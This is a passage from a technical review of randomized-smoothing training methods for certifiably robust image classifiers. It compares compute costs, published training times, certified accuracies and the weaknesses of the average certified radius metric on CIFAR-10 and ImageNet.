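The target ŷ requires extra computation outside the training loop. It is a list of vote shares from another network, which Jeong, Kim and Shin first train with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25 and then query 10,000 times for each CIFAR-10 training image. The queries alone take 5 × 10⁸ forward passes, as much compute as 22 Gaussian runs and more than the CAT-RS training. One set of targets can be used for all three noise levels. On ImageNet, training the extra network and querying it 500 times per image take about as much compute as three Gaussian runs. Jeong, Kim and Shin do not say whether their reported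 training times include computing the targets.

Their ablations on ResNet-20, at σ = 0.50 with 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, show which parts earn their compute:

| Loss | ACR |
|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.523 |
| L_low only | 0.508 |
| L_high only | 0.685 |
| Gaussian augmentation and L_high | 0.694 |
| L_low and L_high on every image | 0.706 |
| CAT-RS | 0.710 |
| CAT-RS with the true label as ŷ | 0.701 |

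Nearly all the gain comes from L_high, the part that needs the attack. Using the prepared targets instead of the true label adds only 0.009 to the ACR, a small gain for 23 Gaussian runs. More noise samples don't reliably help. The ACR was 0.684 with two, 0.710 with four and 0.697 with eight.

The table below compares SmoothMix's scores with those of consistency regularization, alone and combined with SmoothAdv, using ResNet-110 on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The SmoothMix row uses the better variant at each noise level.

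| Method | Cost multiple | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.50 | ACR, σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2 | 0.552 | 0.720 | 0.756 |
| SmoothMix | 9.3 | 0.553 | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| SmoothAdv with consistency | 15–31 | 0.548 | 0.726 | 0.816 |
| CAT-RS | 18.7, plus targets | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 |

At σ = 0.25, SmoothMix takes nearly five times as much compute as consistency regularization for the same ACR. With four noise samples, it reached an ACR of 0.558 at the same compute multiple as CAT-RS. The gains at σ = 0.50 are larger and persist when training is repeated. Over five runs scored on 2,000 test images, Jeong, Kim and Shin measured a mean ACR of 0.717 for consistency regularization, 0.736 for SmoothMix and 0.753 for CAT-RS, with standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.006. SmoothAdv's standard deviation was much larger, at 0.0145, so small differences between single SmoothAdv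 runs on CIFAR-10 are unreliable.

### AdvMacer

AdvMacer first finds an attacked image x̂ in the same way as SmoothAdv, then computes MACER's loss there instead of at the original image:

L_AdvMacer(x) = L_MACER(x̂)

The network therefore has to classify the attacked image correctly and with a wide margin. The radius term uses only the class probabilities already computed for the weight update, so AdvMacer takes the same number of passes as SmoothAdv with the same settings.

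AdvMacer takes less compute than MACER mainly because it trains for 150 epochs instead of 440. At the two lower noise levels, it takes slightly more compute per image, 56 units compared with MACER's 48. Over the whole run, MACER takes 2.5 times as much compute as AdvMacer at those noise levels and five times as much at σ = 1.00. Liu and colleagues describe AdvMacer as 2.5 times faster than consistency regularization, which is hard to reconcile with the pass counts, since consistency regularization takes only 6 units per image over the same number of epochs.

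Liu and colleagues trained SmoothAdv with the same number of samples, steps and epochs, which isolates the effect of the radius term. They scored all the networks on 500 test images.

| Noise level | Cost multiple of both | ACR, SmoothAdv | ACR, AdvMacer | ACR, MACER (47 Gaussian runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 18.7 | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.518 |
| σ = 0.50 | 18.7 | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.682 |
| σ = 1.00 | 9.3 | 0.758 | 0.794 | 0.768 |

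The radius term adds between 0.007 and 0.036 to the score without extra compute. The attack's contribution is less clear because no run uses AdvMacer's schedule without the attack. The nearest comparison is MACER's short schedule, which takes as much compute as 16 Gaussian runs. AdvMacer uses slightly more compute and scores 0.02 to 0.03 higher at σ = 0.25 and 0.50, but the two methods' scores come from different papers.

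On ImageNet, AdvMacer had an ACR of 0.537, 0.837 and 0.989 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.519, 0.801 and 0.971 for SmoothAdv with the same compute. Its lead over MACER is doubtful because Liu and colleagues got only 0.438, 0.628 and 0.634 from their own MACER runs, while MACER's developers had reported 0.544, 0.831 and 1.008. By the developers' figures, AdvMacer roughly matches MACER with about 40% less compute.

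### Averaging several networks

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) train an ensemble of k networks that differ only in their random seeds, and average their logits to form the base classifier. The certificate still holds.

Averaging helps because the networks don't all make mistakes on the same noisy copies. Take the margin by which the true class's logit exceeds that of a rival, and suppose that under noise it has variance s² in each network and correlation ζ between any two networks. The average of k margins then has variance

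(k · s² + k(k − 1) · ζs²)/k² = s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

The variance falls as k grows, but never below ζs², which is the part that all the networks share.

If there are two classes and the margin is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, then p_A = Φ(μ/s) and the certified radius is σμ/s. Averaging k networks leaves μ about the same and reduces s, so the radius grows by a factor of √(k/(1 + ζ(k − 1))). With ζ = 0.3, that factor is 1.37 for three networks, 1.64 for ten and never more than 1.83. If μ is negative, however, averaging makes the classifier wrong more often.

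Horváth and colleagues measured smaller gains over a whole test set, where many images are misclassified or already close to the largest certifiable radius. These are their ACRs for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Networks k | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | Consistency, σ = 0.25 | Gaussian, σ = 1.00 | Consistency, σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.528 | 0.538 | 0.757 |
| 3 | 0.486 | 0.544 | 0.579 | 0.777 |
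| 5 | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.590 | 0.779 |
| 10 | 0.510 | 0.547 | 0.592 | 0.784 |
| 50 | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.597 | 0.788 |

An ensemble of three networks gives about two thirds of the gain that an ensemble of fifty gives. Ensembling helps networks trained with Gaussian augmentation more than those trained with consistency regularization, probably because the consistency penalty has already made each network's predictions vary less under noise.

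Every member needs a full training run, so training compute grows in proportion to k. Ten networks trained with consistency regularization take as much compute as 20 Gaussian runs. At σ = 0.25, that is a third of what one SmoothAdv network takes with eight samples and ten steps, and the ensemble scores higher. The comparison comes out differently at other noise levels, as these results for ResNet-110 show:

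| Noise level | Gaussian runs, one SmoothAdv network | ACR, one SmoothAdv network | ACR, one consistency network (2 runs) | ACR, ten consistency networks (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 61 | 0.527 | 0.546 | 0.583 |
| σ = 0.50 | 15 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.756 |
| σ = 1.00 | 15 | 0.844 | 0.778 | 0.809 |

For σ = 0.50, Horváth and colleagues list two attack steps, but their training time is consistent with ten, the number assumed here. At σ = 1.00, the single SmoothAdv network beats the ensemble with less compute. At σ = 0.25, one consistency network beats SmoothAdv with a thirtieth of the compute, so the other nine networks in the ensemble are needed only for the further gain of 0.037.

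On ImageNet, training three consistency networks takes as much compute as six Gaussian training runs. At σ = 1.00, the three networks combined had an average certified radius (ACR) of 1.108, compared with 1.022 for the best single network. CAT-RS had an ACR of 1.071 and takes about as much compute as eight Gaussian runs, including the compute for its targets.

Ensembles can also mix training methods. Liu and colleagues argue that this helps when networks trained differently are less correlated than networks trained the same way. At σ = 0.50, an ensemble of one AdvMacer and two SmoothAdv networks reached 0.783, compared with 0.772 for three AdvMacer networks with the same total compute. At σ = 0.25, the mixed ensemble did worse (0.572 against 0.583).

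### Certifying an ensemble

Certification also takes k times as much compute with k networks, because every noisy copy has to go through each one. Certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set with ten networks takes about as much compute as 440 Gaussian runs, so training, at 20 runs, is a small part of the total.

Horváth and colleagues also tried using the same certification compute on a single network, with a million noisy copies per image at σ = 0.50. The ACR of a single consistency network rose from 0.708 to 0.752, almost the ensemble's 0.756, with a tenth of the training compute. Much of that rise comes from images for which the network classifies nearly every copy the same way, since a million copies raise the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to about 4.35σ. The ensemble still had higher certified accuracy at every radius that 100,000 copies can certify. With Gaussian augmentation, the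 extra copies raised the ACR only from 0.535 to 0.552, while an ensemble of ten networks reached 0.648.

Horváth and colleagues reduce the computation needed for certification in two ways. Adaptive sampling checks only whether an image's radius reaches a target chosen in advance. The program tests 100 noisy copies, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh ones, and stops as soon as the answer is clear. Because any of the four tests could produce a false certificate, the program gives each a quarter of the allowed error probability. K-consensus runs the most accurate networks first and skips the rest if the first K agree. With K = 5, it kept the full ACR gain of ten networks and made certification 1.6 times faster.

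Together, the two techniques made certifying ten networks 67 times faster for a target radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25, and 12 times faster for a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.50. Both are faster than certifying one network by the usual procedure. But adaptive sampling also speeds up single networks, by as much as 34 times. It only checks a target radius, so it can't supply the individual radii needed for an ACR.

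### Training a second network

Some work from 2025 and 2026 uses the additional compute for a second network instead of a new loss for the base classifier. In the larger setting of *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, fine-tuning the classifier took 5.6 GPU-hours, about 1% of what the noise estimator took.

*RRISE* (2026) trains a network to predict the smoothed classifier's vote shares directly, then calibrates the predictions once to turn them into certified radii with a high-probability guarantee. This is meant to avoid sampling each image from scratch. By the paper's estimate, such sampling takes over 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. That is about five times what Cohen and colleagues used to train their network.

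## Why do papers report different training times for the same method?

Training ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian augmentation took 1.3 hours in one paper, 1.7 in another and 4.6 in a third. Published times for MACER are 14 and 62 hours. Different graphics cards explain only part of the variation. Papers also use the same method name for settings that differ fourfold in compute, and one set of measurements contains an unexplained slow baseline. Ratios between methods' training times are more reliable than the hours themselves. In two of the three main sources, the CIFAR-10 ratios match the pass counts to within 5%.

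### The published timings

*MACER* reports timings from NVIDIA P100 cards, while Horváth and colleagues used RTX 2080 Ti cards and Jeong and Shin used a TITAN X (Pascal). Jeong, Kim and Shin, who developed CAT-RS, later published more timings on a TITAN X. In the table, the measured ratio is a method's time per epoch divided by that of Gaussian augmentation on the same type of card. The predicted ratio is the compute multiple calculated from the pass counts.

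| Card and year | Method | m | T | Epochs | Hours | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, one card** | | | | | | | |
| P100, 2020 | Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 150 | 1.31 | 1 | 1 |
| P100, 2020 | SmoothAdv | 8 | 10 | 150 | 82.92 | 63 | 61 |
| P100, 2020 | MACER | 16 | 0 | 440 | 61.60 | 16 | 16 |
| RTX 2080 Ti, 2021 | Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 150 | 1.74 | 1 | 1 |
| RTX 2080 Ti, 2021 | Consistency | 2 | 0 | 150 | 3.31 | 1.9 | 2 |
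| RTX 2080 Ti, 2021 | SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 | 8 | 10 | 150 | 102.96 | 59 | 61 |
| RTX 2080 Ti, 2021 | SmoothAdv, σ = 0.50 and 1.00 | 2 | 10 | 150 | 27.5 | 16 | 15 |
| TITAN X, 2020 | Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 150 | 4.6 | 1 | 1 |
| TITAN X, 2020 | Consistency | 2 | 0 | 150 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| TITAN X, 2020 | SmoothAdv | 2 | 10 | 150 | 23.1 | 5.0 | 15 |
| TITAN X, 2020 | MACER | 16 | 0 | 150? | 14.1 | 3.1 | 16 |
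| TITAN X, 2022 | SmoothMix | 2 | 4 | 150 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| TITAN X, 2022 | SmoothMix | 4 | 4? | 150 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 18.7 |
| TITAN X, 2022 | CAT-RS | 4 | 4 | 150 | 25.3 | 5.5 | 18.7 |
| **ImageNet, four cards** | | | | | | | |
| P100, 2020 | Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 90 | 53.86 | 1 | 1 |
| P100, 2020 | SmoothAdv | 1 | 2 | 90 | 193.10 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| P100, 2020 | MACER | 2 | 0 | 120 | 117.90 | 1.6 | 2 |
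| RTX 2080 Ti, 2021 | Consistency | 2 | 0 | 90 | 85 | – | 2 |

Values with a question mark are assumptions, because Jeong and Shin do not state how many epochs their timed MACER run lasted, and the timing table for CAT-RS omits the number of attack steps. GPU-hours on ImageNet are four times the hours shown.

One row for the RTX 2080 Ti is also uncertain. Horváth and colleagues list two attack steps for SmoothAdv at σ = 0.50 and ten at σ = 1.00, yet give 27.5 hours for both. Training with two steps would take about 8 hours. Either the list of steps has a misprint or they timed only the run at σ = 1.00.

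### Where the pass counts fit

On the P100 and the RTX 2080 Ti, the pass counts predict every CIFAR-10 ratio closely. They also predict the ratio for a whole run exactly in MACER's case, where the full schedule took 47 times as long as the Gaussian run. Network size makes little difference to the ratio. With ResNet-20, Horváth and colleagues needed 0.40 hours for Gaussian augmentation and 0.77 for consistency regularization, again a ratio of 1.9.

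These timings also show that an attack step in SmoothAdv takes about two units of compute rather than three. With eight samples and ten steps, the compute multiple would be 61 at two units per step and 88 at three, and the measured ratios were 63 and 59. The three SmoothAdv timings on these two cards imply 1.9 to 2.1 units per attack step, so SmoothAdv's code evidently skips the weight gradients during the attack.

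Certification times provide a separate check on the count, because certification uses only forward passes. Horváth and colleagues needed 4.12 hours to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images with one ResNet-110. Each image took about 30 seconds for 100,100 passes, so 50,000 passes, one for each training image, would take 14.8 seconds. Their Gaussian training took 41.8 seconds per epoch, 2.8 times as long, which is close to the count's three units for a weight update.

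The same measurement shows that a card's name is a poor guide to its speed in practice. Cohen and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images with the same network, number of samples and type of card in only 15 seconds per image.

### The slow baseline on the TITAN X

Jeong and Shin's timings fit the prediction for consistency regularization but not for SmoothAdv or MACER. SmoothAdv should have taken 15 times as long as Gaussian augmentation but took only five times as long.

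Dividing the time for an epoch by the number of units per image gives the time needed for one forward pass on each of the 50,000 training images. This should be about the same for every method on a given card, so a timing that is inconsistent with the rest stands out. The table gives the values in seconds.

| Method | P100 | RTX 2080 Ti | TITAN X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
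| Consistency | – | 13.3 | 34.8 |
| SmoothAdv, m = 2 | – | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| SmoothAdv, m = 8 | 10.8 | 13.4 | – |
| MACER | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| SmoothMix, m = 2 | – | – | 10.7 |
| SmoothMix, m = 4 | – | – | 14.3 |
| CAT-RS | – | – | 10.8 |

The times on the P100 differ by 3%, and those on the RTX 2080 Ti by 8%. On the TITAN X, most methods took between 7 and 14 seconds, similar to the other cards, but Gaussian augmentation and consistency regularization took about 35. So these two methods, the simplest ones, took about three times as long as they should have, and SmoothAdv was not unusually fast. At SmoothAdv's speed, Gaussian augmentation would have taken 1.5 hours instead of 4.6.

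The machine or its set-up probably caused the slow times that Jeong and Shin reported, unless the released code differs from the code they timed. The type of card can't be the reason, because SmoothAdv ran at a normal speed on the same type. Separate code is a more plausible cause, since Jeong and Shin trained each baseline with its official implementation, but the MACER paper also used each method's original code, and its CIFAR-10 ratios fit. Horváth and colleagues used the published code of Cohen and colleagues for Gaussian augmentation and that of Jeong and Shin for consistency regularization. Both ran at a normal speed.

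The consistency epochs took 98 seconds longer than the Gaussian ones for only three more units, so the additional passes took three times as long as they should have. Slow image loading doesn't explain this, because it delays every method equally. A delay at the start of each pass doesn't explain it either, because SmoothAdv starts many more passes and would have slowed down the most. The remaining explanations are guesses, such as another job running on the card at the same time or a slow operation tied to each weight update.

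The MACER timing is also hard to explain. If the run lasted 440 epochs, each epoch took 115 seconds with 16 noisy copies of every image, barely longer than a Gaussian epoch with one copy (110 seconds). MACER's passes would then have run five times as fast as SmoothAdv's on the same card, which is very unlikely. If the run lasted 150 epochs, they ran 1.7 times as fast, which is more plausible but still unexplained.

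The timed run was therefore probably much shorter than 440 epochs. But the ACR that Jeong and Shin list beside it, 0.691, is their score for the network that MACER's developers released, which was trained for the full 440 epochs. The time and the score in that row therefore probably come from different runs. At the speed of a 150-epoch run, 440 epochs would have taken about 41 hours.

SmoothMix with four samples also looks slow. It takes 2.7 times as long as with two samples. If that run used eight attack steps instead of four, its time per pass would be 9.1 seconds, close to the others.

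### Why ImageNet doesn't fit

On the P100, an ImageNet epoch with MACER took 1.6 times as long as one with Gaussian augmentation, less than the predicted factor of 2. An epoch with SmoothAdv took 3.6 times as long, more than the predicted 2.3.

Image loading could explain MACER's ratio. Suppose that each epoch takes a fixed time to load images plus a constant time per unit of compute. The Gaussian epoch (2,155 seconds for three units) and the MACER epoch (3,537 seconds for six) would then imply about 460 seconds per unit and 770 seconds of loading, which is over a third of the Gaussian epoch.

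Runs on the RTX 2080 Ti give a similar result. Horváth and colleagues trained a network with consistency regularization in 85 hours on four cards, and Cohen and colleagues trained one with Gaussian augmentation in about three days on four cards of the same type. Consistency regularization therefore took only about 1.2 times as long. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different machines and three days is a round figure.

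Loading time should have lowered SmoothAdv's ratio too, which makes its result harder to explain. Based on the figures above, SmoothAdv's seven units should take about 4,000 seconds per epoch, but the measured time was 7,724. Computing the weight gradients in each attack step would raise the estimate only to about 4,900.

Unlike the CIFAR-10 runs, where the count worked, the ImageNet run used the DDN attack instead of PGD and had to split every attack step among four GPUs and collect the results. Either difference might slow the attack, as might a smaller batch, but nobody has timed the three separately.

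### What the memory figures measure

Jeong and Shin's peak memory figures for CIFAR-10, such as 2.9 GB for Gaussian augmentation and 9.4 GB for MACER, depend on the batch sizes as well as the methods.

The MACER program probably used batches with far fewer original images than Gaussian augmentation did, which would mean about five times as many weight updates per epoch. Gaussian augmentation processes 256 noisy images at a time, one for each original. With the same batch size, MACER would process 16 noisy copies of each original, or 4,096 noisy images. If memory grew in proportion, that would take about 46 GB, but a TITAN X has only 12 GB. At the same memory per noisy image, 9.4 GB is enough for about 830 noisy images, or 16 copies of about 50 originals.

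So we can't conclude from these figures that MACER needs three times as much memory as the other methods. A fair comparison would use the same number of images per weight update for each method, or at least report that number.

### What the speed claims compare

The MACER paper claims that MACER trains four times faster than SmoothAdv on a short schedule of 150 epochs. It lists 21.00 hours for MACER and 82.92 for SmoothAdv at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50. But its SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.25 used eight noise samples, and the one at σ = 0.50 used two. The 82.92 hours match the number of passes needed for eight samples.

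With two samples, SmoothAdv should take a quarter of that, or 20.7 hours. Horváth and colleagues timed both settings and found a ratio of 3.7, which would give about 22 hours. So at σ = 0.50, the short version of MACER takes about as long as SmoothAdv with two samples.

The claim holds at σ = 0.25 for the eight-sample network that the developers chose. But Jeong and Shin chose a four-sample network and found that eight samples gave nearly identical results. The four-sample network would take about 41 hours to train on a P100, only twice as long as the short version of MACER.

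Jeong and Shin say that MACER's developers used 500 consecutive test images for evaluation instead of the full test set, which may be why the two groups disagree about the best network.

The claim that MACER takes 39% less time than SmoothAdv on ImageNet comes from comparing 117.90 hours with 193.10 at σ = 0.25, where SmoothAdv used two DDN steps. At the two higher noise levels, the best SmoothAdv networks used a single PGD step. If one step takes half as long as two, SmoothAdv would need about 123 hours, and MACER's advantage would shrink to about 5%.

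Jeong and Shin's preprint claims that consistency regularization is 2.7 times faster than SmoothAdv, which matches their training times of 8.7 and 23.1 hours. Their consistency run was unusually slow, so the claim understates the advantage. With the same number of samples and attack steps, Horváth and colleagues' timings give a ratio of 8.3, close to the 7.7 predicted by the pass counts. Consistency regularization was 31 times faster than SmoothAdv with eight samples.

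The SmoothAdv training time that Jeong, Kim and Shin compare with CAT-RS was probably measured with two noise samples, not the four they report. They conclude that CAT-RS takes as long as SmoothAdv because they list 25.3 hours for CAT-RS and 23.1 for SmoothAdv, both with four samples. But Jeong and Shin had already published 23.1 hours for SmoothAdv at σ = 0.50, where their best network used two samples, and the two papers also give identical times for Gaussian augmentation and consistency regularization. Perhaps the later paper lists four samples because its table gives scores for σ = 0.25, where the best SmoothAdv network did use four.

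With four samples, SmoothAdv should take about 46 hours. The apparent mistake makes CAT-RS look worse than it is, since its training loop would take little more than half as long as SmoothAdv's with the same number of samples. However, Jeong, Kim and Shin report that CAT-RS takes 2.9 times as long to train as consistency regularization, while the pass counts imply a ratio of 9.3. Most of that difference comes from the slow consistency run.

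Liu and colleagues report that AdvMacer is 2.5 times faster than consistency regularization. They can't mean ordinary consistency regularization, which takes far less compute than AdvMacer, but they may have meant the version that adds the consistency penalty to SmoothAdv. Even then, the pass counts imply that AdvMacer is at most 1.6 times faster with the best SmoothAdv settings.

### Training times on a common scale

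Since the pass counts work on CIFAR-10, we can use them to compare all the methods on one scale. The estimates below multiply Horváth and colleagues' time for Gaussian augmentation (1.74 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti) by each method's whole-run multiple. Each estimate is for training one ResNet-110 at one noise level.

| Method | m | T | Epochs | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 0 | 150 | 1.7 | measured |
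| Consistency regularization | 2 | 0 | 150 | 3.3 | measured |
| SmoothMix | 2 | 4 | 150 | 16 | estimated |
| SmoothAdv | 2 | 10 | 150 | 28 | measured |
| MACER, short schedule | 16 | 0 | 150 | 28 | estimated |
| CAT-RS, without preparing targets | 4 | 4 | 150 | 33 | estimated |
| AdvMacer, σ = 0.25 and 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 150 | 33 | estimated |
| SmoothAdv | 4 | 10 | 150 | 53 | estimated |
| MACER, full schedule | 16 | 0 | 440 | 82 | estimated |
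| SmoothAdv | 8 | 10 | 150 | 103 | measured |

Preparing the targets for CAT-RS would add about 40 hours, but several networks can use the same targets. The estimates for methods that nobody has timed on this card could easily be off by 10%, and by more if the code is inefficient. They are still a better guide than the published hours from different machines. If we compared those hours directly, MACER with 16 samples (14.1 hours on the TITAN X) would appear only three times as slow as Gaussian augmentation.

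### What a fair timing report would contain

Most of these discrepancies would have been easy to spot if the papers had given a few more details. A fair report would include:

- the noise level, number of noise samples, attack steps, epochs and batch size of the run that the researchers actually timed, listed beside the time
- seconds per epoch as well as total hours, so that readers can separate a slow method from a long schedule
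- the type and number of cards, and a Gaussian run on the same machine, preferably with the same code
- the score of the network from the timed run, not of a released network with another schedule
- the time for preparatory work, such as pretraining, computing targets and searching for settings
- the peak memory together with the number of noisy images processed at once
- the source of any timing copied from an earlier paper

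Researchers can check their training times before publication by comparing the time per forward pass across methods. On CIFAR-10, it should be nearly the same for every method on one machine, so a threefold difference needs an explanation. On ImageNet, researchers should also time an epoch that only loads the images, because loading hides part of the difference between methods.

Of the published reports, *MACER* comes closest to this standard. It gives seconds per epoch, epochs, total hours and scores for three methods run on the same machine. But the number of noise samples is in a separate table, so it is easy to miss that the paper lists the same 82.92 hours for two SmoothAdv networks that need very different amounts of computation to train.

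## Does the extra compute buy robustness or only a higher average certified radius?

On CIFAR-10, the training methods that use more compute protect more images against large perturbations, but most of them also classify fewer unaltered images correctly. At σ = 0.50, the best SmoothAdv network has a certified accuracy of 24.0% at radius 1.75, compared with 3.9% for Gaussian augmentation. At radius 0, its accuracy is 53.1%, compared with 65.7% for Gaussian augmentation. The average certified radius (ACR) combines this gain and loss into one number, and Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it.

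### Gains and losses at each radius

The table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, that Jeong and Shin measured at σ = 0.50 on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The figures for consistency regularization come from their preprint, which used the earlier form of the loss. The second column gives the whole-run multiple, which is the total training compute divided by that of a Gaussian run.

| Method | Runs | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | ACR |
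|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 | 0.525 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 2 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 50.9 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 16.1 | 0.725 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 0.737 |
| MACER | 47 | 64.2 | 57.5 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 12.6 | 0.691 |
| SmoothAdv, standard | 61 | 64.4 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 21.8 | 14.0 | 0.689 |
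| SmoothAdv, best | 15 | 53.1 | 49.2 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 24.0 | 0.717 |

Consistency regularization with λ = 10 has 0.9 points lower certified accuracy than Gaussian augmentation at radius 0, but higher certified accuracy at every other radius in the table. It also beats MACER at every radius in the table, with far less compute.

Raising λ to 20 increases the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.725 to 0.737 but lowers certified accuracy at radii from 0 to 0.75, by as much as 5.8 points at radius 0. Tuning SmoothAdv has a similar effect, with a drop of 11.3 points at radius 0. Anyone who picks settings by ACR alone would accept both changes.

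The average certified radius (ACR) is the area under the certified-accuracy curve, so a gain in ACR can be broken down by radius. The best SmoothAdv network has an ACR 0.192 higher than Gaussian augmentation. Radii above 1 contribute about 0.177 of that gain, while radii below 0.5 reduce it by 0.027.

More noise also increases the largest radii, and it takes no extra training compute. But Gaussian augmentation at σ = 1.00 reaches only 11.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.75, and 47.2% at radius 0. The best SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.50 has higher certified accuracy at every radius up to 1.75, so the attack used in training provides a gain that heavier noise alone does not.

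The gaps are smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.50, Sun and colleagues list 57.2% at radius 0 and 28.6% at radius 1.5 for Gaussian augmentation, and 53.6% and 36.8% for SmoothAdv. SmoothAdv's ACR is 12% higher than Gaussian augmentation's, compared with 37% higher on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that the ImageNet networks were trained with a much lighter attack, using one noise sample and one or two steps. Consistency regularization, at 55.0% and 34.8%, is within two points of SmoothAdv at both radii. With 500 test images, the standard error of each figure is about two points, so the order of these two methods is uncertain.

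*MACER* reports that its method has higher certified accuracy than Gaussian augmentation at every radius on ImageNet at σ = 0.50, with 64% against 57% at radius 0 and 31% against 29% at radius 1.5. If that is right, MACER avoids the loss of accuracy altogether. But Liu and colleagues got a much lower ACR when they trained MACER on ImageNet themselves.

### How 500 images can reverse a ranking

The MACER paper reports a higher average certified radius than SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. When Jeong and Shin certified the released networks on all 10,000 test images, SmoothAdv had the higher radius at all three levels.

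| Noise level | MACER, developers' figure | SmoothAdv, same paper | MACER, full test set | SmoothAdv, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.531 | 0.544 |
| σ = 0.50 | 0.726 | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.717 |
| σ = 1.00 | 0.792 | 0.787 | 0.744 | 0.785 |

Jeong and Shin traced the difference to the developers' code, which by default certifies 500 consecutive images. The standard error of an ACR on 500 images, roughly calculated from the certified-accuracy curves, is about 0.016 for σ = 0.25 and 0.03 for σ = 0.50. MACER's drops of 0.025 and 0.035 are therefore not surprising, but they are larger than its earlier lead over SmoothAdv.

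SmoothAdv's scores at the two lower noise levels are slightly lower in *MACER* than on the full test set. If both methods had been tested on the same 500 images, an easy subset should have raised both scores. The likely explanation is that *MACER* reports the original figures for earlier methods wherever these were available, so the methods may have been tested on different images.

Jeong and Shin's own results may partly share the problem. At σ = 1.00, all ten of their accuracies for Gaussian augmentation and all ten for the standard SmoothAdv network are multiples of 0.2 points. A test on 500 images would produce this pattern, but it would be an unlikely coincidence on 10,000.

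### A high score for a useless classifier

MACER's developers introduced the average certified radius (ACR) to this field because two networks are hard to compare by certified accuracy unless one is better at every radius. Sun and colleagues object that a classifier can get a high ACR without being useful.

Take a dataset with K classes and a network that gives every image the most common class. At least 1/K of the images belong to that class, and on those the network is right for every noisy copy. With N noisy copies and an allowed error probability α, each of these images has a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), so

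ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

The right-hand side grows without limit as N increases. To push the ACR above any value M, it is enough to choose N greater than log α / log Φ(MK/σ). (The proof by Sun and colleagues has this fraction upside down, but the theorem holds.)

For CIFAR-10, with ten equal classes and the usual 100,000 copies per image, the formula gives a network that ignores its input an ACR of 0.381 at σ = 1.00. The best trained network in the paper has an ACR of 0.844. At the same σ, the network that ignores its input would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image to overtake it, so this won't happen in practice. Raising the noise level increases its ACR much more easily, because noise doesn't affect its output. At σ = 2.5, it would reach 0.95 with the usual number of copies. Comparing methods at the same σ prevents this.

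Some trained networks give every image the same class, as in the failed SmoothAdv run and the MNIST network with too large a consistency penalty. Jeong and Shin considered this effect of a very large λ desirable in a setting meant to trade accuracy for robustness. They report certified accuracy at each radius next to the ACR, so readers can spot such a network at once.

### The number of noisy copies can change the order

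Sun and colleagues also compare two hypothetical classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, at σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always predicts the same class, and the other classifies every image correctly, with p_A = 0.9. The first three rows of the table are their figures, and the last is calculated from the same formulas.

| Noisy copies N | ACR, always the same class | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
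|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.27 |

The order changes twice between 50 and 200 copies, but these are near ties, so the reversals alone wouldn't mislead anyone much. The last row is more troubling because, at the standard number of copies, a classifier that is wrong on half the images scores 50% higher than one that is right on all of them and certifies each to a radius of about 1.27.

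The cause is the steepness of Φ⁻¹ near 1, which also forced MACER's developers to limit their radius term. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Increases that stay below one half add nothing, so a training method that brings an image from 10% to 45% correct votes does not raise the ACR.

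Whether this is a flaw depends on the attacks a user expects. An extra 0.7 of certified radius raises the ACR by the same amount on an easy image as on a hard one. That extra radius protects against attackers who can make large changes. But if no attacker can change an image by more than 0.5, any radius beyond 0.5 adds no protection, though it still raises the ACR.

### What happens to hard images

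Sun and colleagues tested whether real training methods neglect hard images by measuring how often each network correctly classifies noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. The later methods leave more images close to 0% and more close to 100% than Gaussian augmentation does. Gaussian augmentation has the largest share of images above any threshold between 50% and about 65%, at all three noise levels. A threshold of 65% corresponds to a radius of 0.39σ, or about 0.19 at σ = 0.50, so Gaussian augmentation is ahead of every other method only at very small radii. At larger radii, at least one of them overtakes it. The later methods also leave more images below 50% on ImageNet.

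They also measured the average size of the gradient on easy images (p_A above 0.5) and hard ones (below 0.5), as a rough guide to how much each group influences the weights. These are the results at σ = 0.50:

| Method | Gradient, easy images | Gradient, hard images | Ratio | ACR |
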